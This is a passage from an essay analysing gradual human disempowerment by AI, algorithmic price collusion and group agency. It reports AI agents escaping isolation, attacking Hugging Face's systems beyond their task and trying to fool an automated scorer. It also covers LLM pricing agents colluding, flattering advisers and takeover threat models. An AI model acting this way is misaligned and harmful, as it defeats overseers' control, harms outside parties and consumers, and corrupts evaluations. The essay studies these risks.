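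Kulveit and co-authors (2025) based their thesis of gradual disempowerment on institutions losing their dependence on people. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a version of their paper for a machine learning conference, distinguishes explicit control over institutions, such as voting and choosing what to buy, from the implicit influence people have because economies, states and cultures can't work without them. A factory owner who cares nothing for his workers still has to keep them well enough to work, unless machines can do everything they did. People could still vote and buy things, but their votes and purchases would count for less, because people without wages have little to spend and a government that ignores an election result has less to fear from people whose work it can do without.

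This argument requires only that AI do people's jobs well and cheaply, not that it want anything. How much agency that takes is a separate question.

### From wages to political leverage

Suppose a country's government raises 100 billion a year from people's pay, their spending and the profits of firms that employ them. A month-long general strike costs it nearly all of that month's revenue, about 8 billion, so ministers negotiate. Thirty years later, AI does most of the work, and the government raises 200 billion a year, 190 billion of it from the profits of automated firms. If everyone who still has a job goes on strike for a month, the government loses less than 1 billion and the power stations keep running. Ministers may still negotiate because they are decent or want to be re-elected, but the strike no longer forces them to.

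Rulers have also had to worry about whether their soldiers would obey. In Petrograd in 1917, troops sent to put down demonstrations joined them, and the tsar abdicated within days. Armed drones sent in place of those troops would not have joined the demonstrators.

Some steps in this chain have much better support than others.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| AI does most paid work, so wages shrink as a share of income | Conjecture: firms have adopted AI unevenly so far |
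| The state lives mainly on taxes from AI profits | Conjecture, but likely if wages shrink and the state can still collect taxes |
| People demand less of a state that doesn't tax their work | Evidence from experiments on taxation; analogy when applied to AI |
| A state that doesn't need its people's taxes gives them less say | Disputed evidence from oil states; analogy when applied to AI |
| People can't win their influence back | Conjecture |
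| Owners and rulers lose control too | Conjecture, and the most disputed step |

Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, though pensioners do little paid work. This is a problem for the argument that institutions will neglect people they don't depend on. Pensioners vote and have younger relatives, and workers expect to grow old. A defender of the argument can answer that these countries still need the workers. No country has yet stopped needing people, so the defender has to rely on the nearest comparison.

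### What oil income does to democracy

That comparison is with states that rely on oil revenue. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, trace the idea to Hossein Mahdavy's 1970 essay on Iran. Mahdavy observed that a government with enough oil money can grow without taxing its citizens and so becomes independent of them. Later writers summed this up as "no representation without taxation", reversing the old slogan.

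*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies the comparison to AI and adds that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is hard to believe of Saudi Arabia or Oman, and the theory doesn't depend on citizens being poor. Andersen, Hamang and Ross explain in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (2022) that rulers are thought to use oil money to keep taxes low and public spending high, which dampens demands for democracy, and to buy the loyalty of the armed forces. If AI profits had the same effect, people could live comfortably without having a say in how they are governed.

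Researchers disagree about whether oil does this. Ross (2015) surveyed the field and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. But Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed individual countries over time and found no sign that dependence on oil or minerals undermined democracy. They published a later version in 2011 with data going back to 1800.

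Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed those data and found that both sides were partly right. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries became democratic more than twice as often as the oil producers. They attribute the change to the 1970s, when governments in the developing world seized oil industries whose profits had mostly gone to foreign companies. Oil did little harm to democracy until the state collected the money. So the comparison with oil fits a country that successfully taxes AI profits. A country whose AI profits all went to foreign firms would have a different problem, because its government could do without its workers but would also be poor.

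If oil income weakens democracy, running out of oil should strengthen it. Andersen and colleagues studied 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Many countries were becoming more democratic in those decades anyway, but after 15 years, democracy scores had still risen by about 9 percentage points relative to the general trend among these oil producers. Government revenue fell after the peak, while protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive. Andersen and colleagues think the oil decline is the most likely cause, but caution that something else might have happened at the same time. The former big producers remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

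This is a mildly encouraging sign that people can regain influence, since they seem to have gained some when governments needed their money again. But AI profits might not run out the way oil fields do.

Other researchers doubt that the pattern is general. Smith and Waldner argue that the curse occurs overwhelmingly in the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that oil may recently have helped some democracies elsewhere survive. Swenson and Schmoll (2026), in *Ballots over Barrels*, studied Guyana, where ExxonMobil found vast deposits in 2015 and oil now supplies over 37% of government revenue. They blame the country's democratic troubles on winner-take-all elections, ethnic division and parties with little commitment to democracy, all of which predate the discovery. They add that established democracies such as Norway have avoided the curse.

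Institutions seem to explain much of the difference. *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) found that offshore oil royalties, which Brazil's rules allocate to towns almost at random, helped incumbents win re-election where institutions were weak. *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, which pools many studies, likewise reports a negative link between oil and democracy that varies with region and institutions.

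The evidence is therefore stronger for the prediction that AI income would help dictators stay in power than for the prediction that it would turn an established democracy into a dictatorship. Norway isn't a full test of the second prediction, though, because it still needs Norwegians to work, pay taxes and serve in the army.

Two experiments test more directly whether taxation makes people demand a say. Weigel, in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, studied a campaign that collected property tax in randomly selected neighbourhoods of a large Congolese city. Residents there were about 5 percentage points more likely than others to attend a town hall meeting or submit an evaluation of the government, a 31% increase. In *Accountability and taxation*, taxing people raised their demand for accountability when they had earned the money and held it before paying. Taxes on AI profits would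 meet neither condition. A government could give everyone a share of the profits and tax part of it back, but people would still not have earned the money.

### Rich but without influence

Kulveit and co-authors distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people lose influence compared with AI systems but may be richer than they are now. In the absolute kind, they can no longer secure even what they need to live.

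Suppose the economy grows 500-fold, while the share of spending that people control falls from 100% to 1%. People then have five times as much to spend as they do today, but automated firms buying from one another account for the other 99% of spending. Few people would complain in the early years. They would have trouble later if the automated firms outbid them for farmland. Kulveit and co-authors think a relative loss could end in extinction in this way, because human life takes a lot of resources.

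*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also considers a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but have lost any influence over where civilisation is going. It counts this as permanent disempowerment only if they have no realistic way to regain it.

Kulveit and co-authors expect disempowerment to be permanent mainly because losses in the economy, culture and the state could reinforce one another. People who lost their wages would normally ask the state to tax the automated firms. But those firms could spend part of their profits on lobbying, and on films, news and online companions that make objections to AI seem old-fashioned. Voters who had absorbed this view would elect governments that let the firms expand further. Each loss would weaken a means of reversing the others. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that such accounts assume, openly or not, that AI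 progress continues without interruption. A long pause would give people time to organise while firms and governments still needed them.

### Davidson's objection

Tom Davidson (2025) accepts that much of this could explain how most people lose power, but doubts that everyone would. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, notes he called very rough, he argues that the convincing versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power.

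His economic argument starts from the claim that if AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income goes to the people who own the machines. They could have AI invest the money for them, much as a venture capital fund does for its clients today. If AI systems were paid, they would compete until their pay barely covered the cost of running them, because copies are cheap to make. Governments could tax whatever was left. Competition wouldn't force owners to give up their property, since an owner could compete by telling the AI to earn as much as possible without ever checking in.

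Davidson expects people with money to keep control of culture as well, because they are its paying audience. He also finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who lead the main governments and AI companies could lose control if their AI did what they wanted. Truthful AI advisers would warn them, and the leaders would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes restraint easier. He guesses that all humans being disempowered despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

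David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, objected that the feedback between the economy and culture could easily work against people instead of preserving their power. Davidson answered that he couldn't see why the economy, culture and the state wouldn't reinforce one another in people's favor, since people start out with influence in all three. Both are right about feedback, because it strengthens whatever trend is already under way. Mutual reinforcement might therefore make a loss of power hard to reverse, but we need other evidence that the loss will begin.

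### Who the AI would serve

Kulveit's main reply is that AI will serve institutions rather than the people nominally in charge of them. He thinks a president or chief executive often serves the organisation more than they control it. If a government's AI systems follow the aims of the state as a whole, officials will approve decisions they don't really make. If the systems obey the president personally, a republic becomes a dictatorship, which both officials and citizens would fight.

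Davidson asked in return why the people at the top wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals, and why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people. These are good questions about the early years, when ministers still understand the work and can have the software rewritten. They are less convincing about a ministry that has delegated for decades, because its minister may have the authority to change the software but not know what the change would do.

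Kulveit also replied that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it. Davidson answered that this is already true. David Duvenaud, another co-author, said that losing property would become more dangerous. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve, and if nobody could earn wages, everyone would be in the pensioner's position. Duvenaud also pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. A commenter responded that such rules hinder AI systems at least as much as people, and Davidson took the rules as a further reason to expect wealth to collect among the few people allowed to invest. Duvenaud's point about pensions is strong for people who depend on the state, but those who control it are in much less danger.

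On culture, Kulveit objected that what people read and watch changes their tastes, and so what they will pay for. Anonymous social media accounts run by people with almost no money already influence some of the very rich. Davidson replied that people would own the AI systems that produced the culture. But ownership does little to protect the audience, because people already publish clickbait for money, as Duvenaud noted.

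Krueger doubted that elites would coordinate. Even a deal that benefits everyone can fail if there is no obvious way to split the gains. He also imagined leaders accepting a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI takes over and does as it pleases. Leaders who refused would fall behind those who accepted. But an AI that will do as it pleases has aims of its own, so this scenario does not qualify as a route to disempowerment without a strong agent. Neither does Krueger's related worry that people may deliberately build power-seeking AI and hand power to it.

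Part of the disagreement is about the word "misalignment". Kulveit said that his argument works even if AI does roughly what its developers want and approve of, though not if "aligned" means that AI carries out whatever humanity would want after long reflection. Dung uses the word in relation to what designers want, and in that sense Kulveit's version doesn't require misalignment. Misalignment also wouldn't by itself imply a strongly agentic system. Carlsmith's power-grid AI, which neglects one town in certain storms, is misaligned but doesn't seek power over anyone. Davidson grants that AI could be misaligned without seeking power, and calls this version of gradual disempowerment distinct and worth some consideration.

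He doubts that such a halfway state would last. Owners could set millions of fast AI researchers to work on alignment. If these systems were honest enough to make some progress, each generation would help improve the next, though this argument assumes that owners want truthful AI.

### How kings lost power

Kulveit uses the British monarchy to support his view of institutions. Officials have collected customs duties in the monarch's name since about the 13th century. Early kings had a large say in what the duties were and could spend the proceeds. The present king has almost no say in either, though the tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. People could likewise receive income on paper but have no say in how it is used.

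A commenter objected that the British monarchy did not lose its power gradually and peacefully. Charles I was beheaded after trying to rule against Parliament, and James II was deposed after trying again. The American colonies broke away by force, and the French beheaded Louis XVI. British kings then thought it wise to give up their remaining powers when Parliament asked. The commenter thought the equivalent would be AI systems overthrowing some governments by force and the rest surrendering, which is a takeover.

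The commenter is right about how the power moved, but Parliament was full of people who wanted power, so the example fails the test for the same reason as Henry VI and his advisers. It does show that a title can last for centuries after its holders lose control, and Davidson's argument relies heavily on titles such as shareholder and president.

The same commenter suggested that persuasion was a closer parallel. Most of the best writers were commoners, so aristocrats read authors like Voltaire who argued against aristocratic power, and some were convinced. AI that produced most of what people read might persuade them to give up their own influence. But the court tolerated Voltaire because witty writers were scarce. AI would make witty writing plentiful, so a group with 1% of the money might produce material as engaging as everyone else's, and readers could choose the side they preferred.

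### Power for a few people or for nobody

Participants in this debate conflate two predictions, that most people will lose power to a few and that humanity as a whole will lose it. The first requires only that owners and officials stop needing most people. Davidson distinguishes this route from a coup because nobody has to plan it: those at the top let markets and competition run, and everyone else gradually loses influence.

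Humanity loses power only if owners and officials lose control too, and oil states provide no evidence of that, since oil has not disempowered the Saudi royal family, for example. Hardly anyone in the exchange disputes that AI could concentrate power, so the disagreement is mostly about whether the few people still holding it would lose it too.

At that last step, a small group can reach an agreement more easily than a large one, as Davidson says, but concentration also leaves fewer people able to object if the group chooses badly. Another reply to Davidson suggested that a ruler or billionaire might prefer to replace humanity, for example with simulations of its finest moments, rather than pay to support billions of actual people. The AI in this scenario could be perfectly obedient, since a person makes the decision.

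Davidson also tried to make the strongest case against his own view. In one version, about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete, and people come to accept AI systems that keep more than 99% of what they produce for their own purposes. Those systems have goals beyond their assigned tasks, so this version doesn't support the many-systems reply. In the other version, developers know how to align AI, but customers prefer systems that tell them they are right. Companies that sell blunt advice lose business, and the rest persuade themselves that their flattering systems are honest. Governments buy systems that justify what they already wanted to do, and no trusted adviser warns people that they are losing control.

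The flattery version passes the test, and some evidence supports its first step. El and Zou's models mostly became less truthful after training on what simulated audiences liked, and users of Claude gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. Davidson found the story more convincing than he had expected but still rated the danger fairly low. AI has to be truthful wherever customers can check it, which may make it truthful elsewhere, and a company's staff have strong reasons to want honest advice for themselves. Neither El and Zou's study nor the Claude ratings show what kind of adviser a head of state whose position was in danger would choose.

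### Whether people would react in time

Davidson is somewhat reassured that the process is slow. People might not notice an AI takeover until it was too late to stop, but they could watch gradual disempowerment happen, understand it better than anyone can today, and use AI to help fix it. They would also all have a reason to act if everyone were losing power.

In the country with the 200 billion budget, however, people lose their leverage as the evidence of danger builds. While AI profits supply a tenth of revenue, a strike still hurts, but the danger looks speculative. By the time the danger is plain, AI profits supply 95% of revenue and a strike is useless. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* concludes that governments should pass taxes on AI while they still have a reason to care about the people who would benefit. Relative disempowerment makes early action less likely, since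 people whose incomes are rising have little reason to strike. Davidson concedes a similar problem with AI advisers, which he thinks are more likely to warn of mass death than of a future that is merely much worse than it could have been.

Leaders of institutions could act much later than other people, because they would keep their leverage for longer. But they could change course only if their institutions still obeyed them. Kulveit calls states and large corporations "superagents". If he is right that they have aims of their own, disempowerment may involve a strong agent even if no single AI is one.

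## Whether many weak agents can together act as a strong one

If states and corporations can have aims of their own, a large collection of AI systems might have them too. Each system could be weakly agentic while the collection made long-term plans and took opportunities to gain power. Humanity would then face a strong agent that wasn't located in any single machine. This is possible in principle, since people make plans even though no single neuron does. But it is hard to tell when a collection of parts is an agent.

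Suppose that interest rates on small loans double in a town where every bank uses a lending program. In one version, each program raises its rates to cover losses as more borrowers default. Higher rates cause more defaults, so the programs raise rates again. The town's high rates are a side effect that no program aims at. In another version, each program has learned that when it lowers its rates, the others lower theirs and every bank earns less, so it keeps its rates high. The programs coordinate without an agreement. In the last version, the programs share records and follow a procedure for deciding what rates the town should have and what each program should do about it. Together they may be a group agent, a collection organised so that the whole has goals and judgements of its own and acts on them.

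Borrowers pay the same in every version until a new bank opens and charges less. If the high rates are a side effect, the new bank wins customers. If the programs are coordinating, they cut their rates until the new bank gives up and raises its own. A group agent could do that too, but it might also buy the new bank or persuade the council to refuse it a licence. Dung's premise 4, that somebody will build a misaligned AI that tries to disempower humanity, requires an agent that looks for means like these.

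### Side effects with no common aim

The loan officers forgot their skills and the strikers lost their leverage as side effects, since nothing in those examples aimed at either result. But the process as a whole might still have an aim. Critch's robust processes reach the same outcome regardless of who takes part, and they recover from disturbances. Dung describes minimal goal-directedness in much the same way. By that standard, a competitive market might have a minimal degree of agency.

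A market would have only a trace of agency, which puts it near the thermostat end of Grace's spectrum. It replaces a slow firm because the firm's customers leave, and nothing in the market has to foresee what would happen if they stayed. If voters were about to pass a law that slowed every firm down, particular firms might lobby against it, but the market itself would have no plan to stop them.

### Prices that stay high without an agreement

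Coordination can look much more like a conspiracy. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated a market in which two firms each let a simple program set their prices. The programs used Q-learning, a form of learning by trial and error. Each kept a table that estimated the present and future profit from every price it could set, given the two firms' prices in the previous period. With 15 possible prices per firm, there were 15 × 15 = 225 pairs of previous prices, so each table held 225 × 15 = 3,375 estimates.

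After each period, a program revised the estimate for the price it had just charged:

new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit earned + *δ* × best estimate for the new situation)

*α* is the speed of learning, and *δ* is the weight on the next period's profit relative to this one's. Suppose *α* is 0.15, *δ* is 0.95 and the old estimate for a price is 2,000. If the program charges that price and earns 120, and its best estimate for the new situation is 2,100, the new estimate is 0.85 × 2,000 + 0.15 × (120 + 0.95 × 2,100), or about 2,017. The program is then slightly more likely to charge that price when the same situation comes up. It tries many prices at random early on, and later nearly always picks the one with the highest estimate. The only information about the other firm used in the calculation is its last price.

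Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome with an index of profit:

index = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Suppose each firm would earn 100 under competition and 200 if a monopolist set both prices. If each earns 180, the index is (180 − 100) / (200 − 100) = 0.8, so the firms have captured 80% of what they could gain by not competing. In the simulations, the index ranged from 0.7 to 0.9, depending on how fast the programs learned and how much they experimented. It fell as more firms joined but was still substantial with three or four.

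High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might just have been bad at setting prices. So Calvano and colleagues looked at what happened after one program cut its price. The other cut its price in response, and both prices then gradually returned to their old level, which made the original cut unprofitable. Programs with no record of the last prices, which therefore couldn't respond to a cut, gained little more than the coarse list of possible prices would have given them anyway. Programs that gave little weight to future profits also gained little. With *δ* at 0.35, the index was 0.16, and the coarse price list could account for about 0.12 of that.

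With mid-range settings, the programs needed an average of 850,000 periods of practice to settle down, although prices began to rise much earlier. That many periods would take more than 2,300 years if a firm changed its price once a day, or about 20 months if it changed its price every minute.

Language models don't have this limitation. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with pairs of GPT-4 agents. The agents saw past prices and their own sales, could not exchange messages, and were told to maximise long-run profit. Within 300 periods they were charging well above the competitive price. How much they earned depended on the wording of the instructions. Agents reminded to focus on profit earned nearly as much as a monopolist would. Agents told that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales earned less,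 though still more than under competition.

The agents wrote down plans for the next period, some of which warned against starting a price war. To test whether the warnings affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an earlier point, replaced an agent's plans with such a warning, and ran it again. The warning led to substantially higher prices. The main results also held with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models that chose how much to produce of several goods divided the market between them.

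Economists call this autonomous algorithmic collusion. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) defines it as above-competitive outcomes that learning programs produce without humans explicitly designing them to collude. Such collusion is good evidence that weakly agentic systems can sustain an outcome that harms other people. It also falls outside most competition policy, which typically targets explicit agreements, as Calvano and colleagues point out.

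But a pair of pricing programs is not a strong agent. If one firm replaced its program with one that always undercut the other's price, the other program could respond only by changing its own price. It could not try to get the old program restored, for example by bribing the first firm's manager. The programs coordinated because high prices earned more for both. Programs in banks, courts and ministries would coordinate against human influence only if that influence lowered each program's score on its own task. This could happen if, for example, appeals to a human slowed all of them down, but the pricing experiments don't test this possibility.

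### What makes a group an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed the best-known account of group agency in a book published in 2011. List applies it to machines in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. On this account, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. Firms, courts and nation states can meet these conditions. The pedestrians on a street don't meet them as a group, and neither do workers on strike, who cooperate but still act as individuals.

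List's main reason for taking group agents literally is that social scientists can't explain some behaviour without them. Economists predict a firm's behaviour by assuming that it seeks profit, much as they would predict a person's. List argues that if the best explanations need an agent, that is a provisional reason to believe there is one. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, questions whether groups really exist and contrasts List and Pettit's view with one based on how individuals align their intentions.

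A voting problem shows how a group's judgement can differ from its members'. Suppose a bank lends only if an applicant has enough income and sound collateral, and three programs vote on each condition.

| | Enough income (*p*) | Sound collateral (*q*) | Both (*p* and *q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Program 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Program 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

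Each program is consistent, but the majority accepts *p*, accepts *q*, and rejects "*p* and *q*". To be consistent, the bank must hold a view that most of its programs reject. If it keeps the majority's answers on income and collateral, it must accept "*p* and *q*" and make a loan that two of its three programs would refuse. If it refuses the loan, it must deny *p* or *q*, each of which most of the programs accept.

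Suppose the bank adds a third condition, a good payment history, and each program rejects the applicant on a different condition. Each condition then passes by two votes to one, so the bank lends, though all three programs would have refused the loan alone. List mentions such extreme cases, in which no member shares the group's view.

The loan decision belongs to the bank, not to any of its programs. But a clerk could count the votes by hand, and nothing in the example gives the bank a long-range goal. List's conditions for agency are also modest. He allows that animals and robots can meet them, and Grace's imagined system that makes Walmart profitable without doing anything drastic would meet them too. Inferring that a collection of programs would seek power because it is an agent in this sense would repeat the earlier equivocation on "agent".

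A strong group agent would also need to plan. If one program held the plan and assigned the tasks, that program would be all or most of the strong agent. But the group might also plan without any single program holding the plan. One program might buy land, another draft contracts, and a third rank officials by how easily they change their minds, each because the group's procedures assigned it the task. Every step might look harmless in isolation. But the procedures would have to keep generating new steps as circumstances changed and people objected. A fixed set of rules couldn't do this, just as Grace's house-tidying machine can't find a new route to a tidy house.

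### General ability spread over many systems

Groups of AI systems can already do things their individual members can't. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial report that none of the agents involved could produce alone. One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs the analysis, and a fourth assigns the work and writes the summary.

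Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind think artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any task people routinely do) may first appear as a patchwork of narrower agents. The agents might form organisations, such as fully automated firms, or just trade with one another, coordinated by prices. Groups of agents would have advantages over groups of people. Their members can exchange information very quickly, copies of one model have less to disagree about, and a single coordinator could deal with every member directly, without layers of managers.

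Such a patchwork might become generally capable without anyone noticing. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for teams that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve, and for stable clusters of agents that communicate heavily. The change could be gradual, or sudden if somebody introduced a better program for distributing tasks. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model in which better coordination alone can turn a crowd of agents into an organised collective. Tests of individual agents would therefore miss the change. However, crude agents can sustain only a simple division of labour, such as a coder and a reviewer.

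This work is mainly about ability, so it supports premise 1 of Dung's argument more than premise 4. Even if no single system could overpower humanity, a large number of them together might. But their combined ability doesn't determine what the collection would try to do, or whether it would try to do anything. A market, for example, can find the cheapest way to make a pencil without having any goal of its own. Tomašev and colleagues describe patchwork general intelligence as "a state of affairs" rather than an entity, and their proposals concern large networks that don't exist yet.

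### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

One incident came closer to a collective with an aim. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on a set of hacking tasks, each supposedly isolated from the rest. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an outside account of the incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied more than 70,000 messages and files, along with records of about 1,300 agents' actions and written reasoning.

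An error in the test gave many of the agents impossible tasks. They wanted the automatic scorer to pass them anyway, and most joined the attack hoping to learn how the scorer worked. A few agents took charge and assigned work to others, who passed parts of it on. The agents made rules about who could change shared files and how to veto a risky step. One agent that was running low on its budget handed its notes to a successor. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances because the results might help the rest, and referred to the "collective" in their reasoning. METR thinks the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a long time to work.

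The agents were also poorly organised. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when nobody answered. The agents spent days trying to fool a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put in place. They could have passed by handing in answers they had worked out within hours. Activity fell sharply on 12 July when many agents stopped running at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. METR warns that the AI it relied on heavily to read the records may have made the agents look more coordinated than they were.

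The agents had some of what List says a group agent needs. Their shared messages recorded what they took to be true, including the mistake about the check, and they had a common aim and ways to act on it. But individual agents' inclinations explain most of what happened. Each was trying to pass, and many were disposed to help others like themselves. Strikers also make sacrifices for one another, but List doesn't count a strike as a group agent. The division of labour is better evidence of a group agent, because it partly survived the loss of the attack's main coordinators. By the next day, another agent had become an important coordinator of those still running.

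It is doubtful that the members were weak agents. A weakly agentic system doesn't pursue its task by every effective means, and these agents broke into another company's computers to pass a test. Many noted in their reasoning that this was outside their task but carried on. A few held back, though, including one that refused to take part and another that avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. The agents' goal also came from the assignment, and METR found little sign of ambitions beyond the test. They were closer to strong agents in their choice of means than in the reach of their goals. So the incident doesn't meet the criterion for a route without a strong agent, under which a task counts as assigned only if the system pursues it in the weak sense.

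The agents also varied little. About 95% were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model, and most or all of the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. A thousand copies with the same tendencies are in some ways more like one system running a thousand times than like the separate programs of banks, courts and ministries. Dung's original argument already allows for an AI that runs as many copies, so the incident supports that argument at least as much as it supports the many-systems reply.

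### A collective as the subject of premise 4

If some future collection of weak systems did become a strong agent, Premise 4 could be true of collections, meaning that at least one of the misaligned collections capable of disempowering humanity would try to do so. This would answer the equivocation objection, because the weak agents that Grace says market pressure would produce would together form the strong one.

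The other premises would need rewording. Dung writes about what somebody will build, but a collection might form without anybody building it, as the group of OpenAI agents did. "Misaligned" is harder to apply, because it means not trying to do what the designers want, and such a collection may have no designers. One could compare its aims with the wishes of the people who deployed its members, but if a hundred firms each deployed a program, they may all have wanted different things.

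The reasons for premise 4 would also have to apply to the collection as a whole. Instrumental convergence gives a collection a reason to seek power only if the collection has a final goal and chooses actions according to how well they serve that goal. If each member refuses steps that go beyond its own task, every step of a plan to seize power has to look like part of some member's task. A company planning fraud has a similar problem if its accountants won't forge documents. Such refusals lower the chance of success, *p*, in Dung's condition *pV* > *C*.

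An agent can also do great harm without trying to. List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the ferry company was careless at every level. On List and Pettit's view the company was an agent, but it wasn't trying to kill anyone. A collection of AI systems could likewise be an agent and leave people powerless through neglect, and Premise 4 would still be false of it.

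If the collection is not a strong agent, it does not support premise 4. The many-systems route then needs its own premises about delegation, competition and institutions that no longer depend on people. A defender who answers the equivocation objection by saying that the systems have no common aim can't also explain people's failure to regain control in the same scenario by saying that the systems would collectively resist.

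### Whether corporations would count too

Corporations are a good test case because they are groups of people that pursue goals and can do more than any one person. Grace rewrites the usual argument for existential risk from AI with "corporation" in place of "AI". In this version, goal-directed corporations do better than aimless ones, their goals differ from humanity's, and nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals people would want them to have, so they should be expected to take control of the future. Grace agrees that corporations cause real problems, but people don't generally consider these deadly to humanity, so she concludes that the argument proves too much.

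She suggests three replies: the people who make up corporations can restrain them somewhat, corporations aren't clever enough, and they aren't coherent enough. But anyone making the original argument would then have to state these limits and show that AI doesn't share them.

The reply about coherence is the weakest as it stands. List thinks a profit-maximising firm may be a better example of the self-interested, rational agent of economic theory than any human being. But real firms are less coherent than that, because their departments quarrel and their managers look after their own careers. A bakery chain that could earn more by making weapons will usually keep baking. Most firms are therefore weakly agentic, but there have been exceptions. The East India Company began as a trading company and came to rule much of India with its own army, until the British government took over in 1858. So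 a corporation can behave like a strong agent, though a state can still stop it.

A better reply is that corporations consist of people. A firm can do only what enough of its staff are willing to do, and staff can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. They also have families who would suffer from any harm the firm did to the public. A firm staffed by AI would lose most of these restraints. Its programs might refuse a plainly criminal order but still carry out many small tasks that together did the same damage. Human directors who understood the firm and could stop it would still hold its power. But if they only approved whatever the software proposed, the firm could be a strong agent made of weak ones.

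If corporations are agents, then group agency alone isn't enough to make a collective dangerous, because corporations have had it for centuries while depending on people to do their work. This doesn't rule out a dangerous collective. However, an AI-staffed firm would escape that dependence only if its programs could do the work without people, and some of that work may require more than weak agency.

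## How much agency an AI needs to replace people

A weakly agentic system can easily do some of the work in an AI-staffed firm, such as predicting who will repay a loan, because it takes no planning. But the firm also has to decide which markets to enter, find a new supplier when the old one fails, and notice when last year's strategy has stopped working. A critic can use this to pose a dilemma for the many-systems reply. If AI systems are too weak to plan and adapt, they can't replace managers, officials and researchers, so people keep the influence that comes with those jobs. Systems that can replace them may well be strongly agentic, in which case the reply no longer describes a world of weak agents.

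This is the most serious problem for the reply, because its accounts of delegation, competition and institutions that no longer need people all depend on software being able to do people's jobs.

### If the systems are too weak to plan

Suppose a bank employs 1,000 people, and software that can't plan replaces 950 of them. The other 50 set the bank's strategy, negotiate with regulators and fix the software's mistakes. The bank would stop running if those 50 resigned together, so each of them has more leverage than before, while the 950 have none. If this happened in every firm and ministry, most people would lose their wages and the power to strike.

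Weak systems could therefore take influence away from most people. Humanity as a whole could still determine its future, though, because nothing could run without the people who had not been replaced. So this half of the dilemma is an objection to the claim that everyone would lose control, but not to the claim that most people would.

The remaining 50 might also lose control, since they would rely on software's summaries of work they had never done. But they would keep having to solve the problems that the software couldn't adapt to. For example, a new kind of fraud would get past the lending program until a person figured it out. If nobody could, the bank would fail and people would have to lend in some other way. A society full of such systems might break down badly, but a breakdown would usually force people to start making decisions again.

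### Drexler's services

The other half of the dilemma assumes that a system able to replace managers will be strongly agentic. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had already argued against this kind of assumption in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services. Each service, such as translating a document or checking a circuit design for faults, delivers a limited result with limited resources in a limited time. Developing new services would be a service too, so the collection could grow until it covered nearly every task people wanted done, including AI research. Drexler accepted that people could build a single, general agent, but he thought it would offer them little that services couldn't.

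Suppose a health ministry wants to open a new hospital in five years. One AI service forecasts the number of patients, another draws up plans, a third checks them against the building code, and a fourth compares builders' bids. Officials choose between the options and pass each result to the next service. The ministry can get its hospital without any of these systems having a goal beyond its own task.

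It is harder to see how this would work without the officials. Suppose the project has 500 steps that must all be right, and each service gets its step right 99% of the time. The chance of completing all 500 without a mistake is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. If something catches and repairs 95% of the mistakes, the chance rises to 0.9995⁵⁰⁰, or about 78%. But catching the mistakes requires understanding what the steps are for, because a ward drawn perfectly from a bad forecast will pass any check of the drawing alone. Whatever does this also has to change the plan when the steel supplier goes bankrupt, and keep the project to its original purpose for five years. Coordinating the services therefore requires much of the agency that the services themselves lacked.

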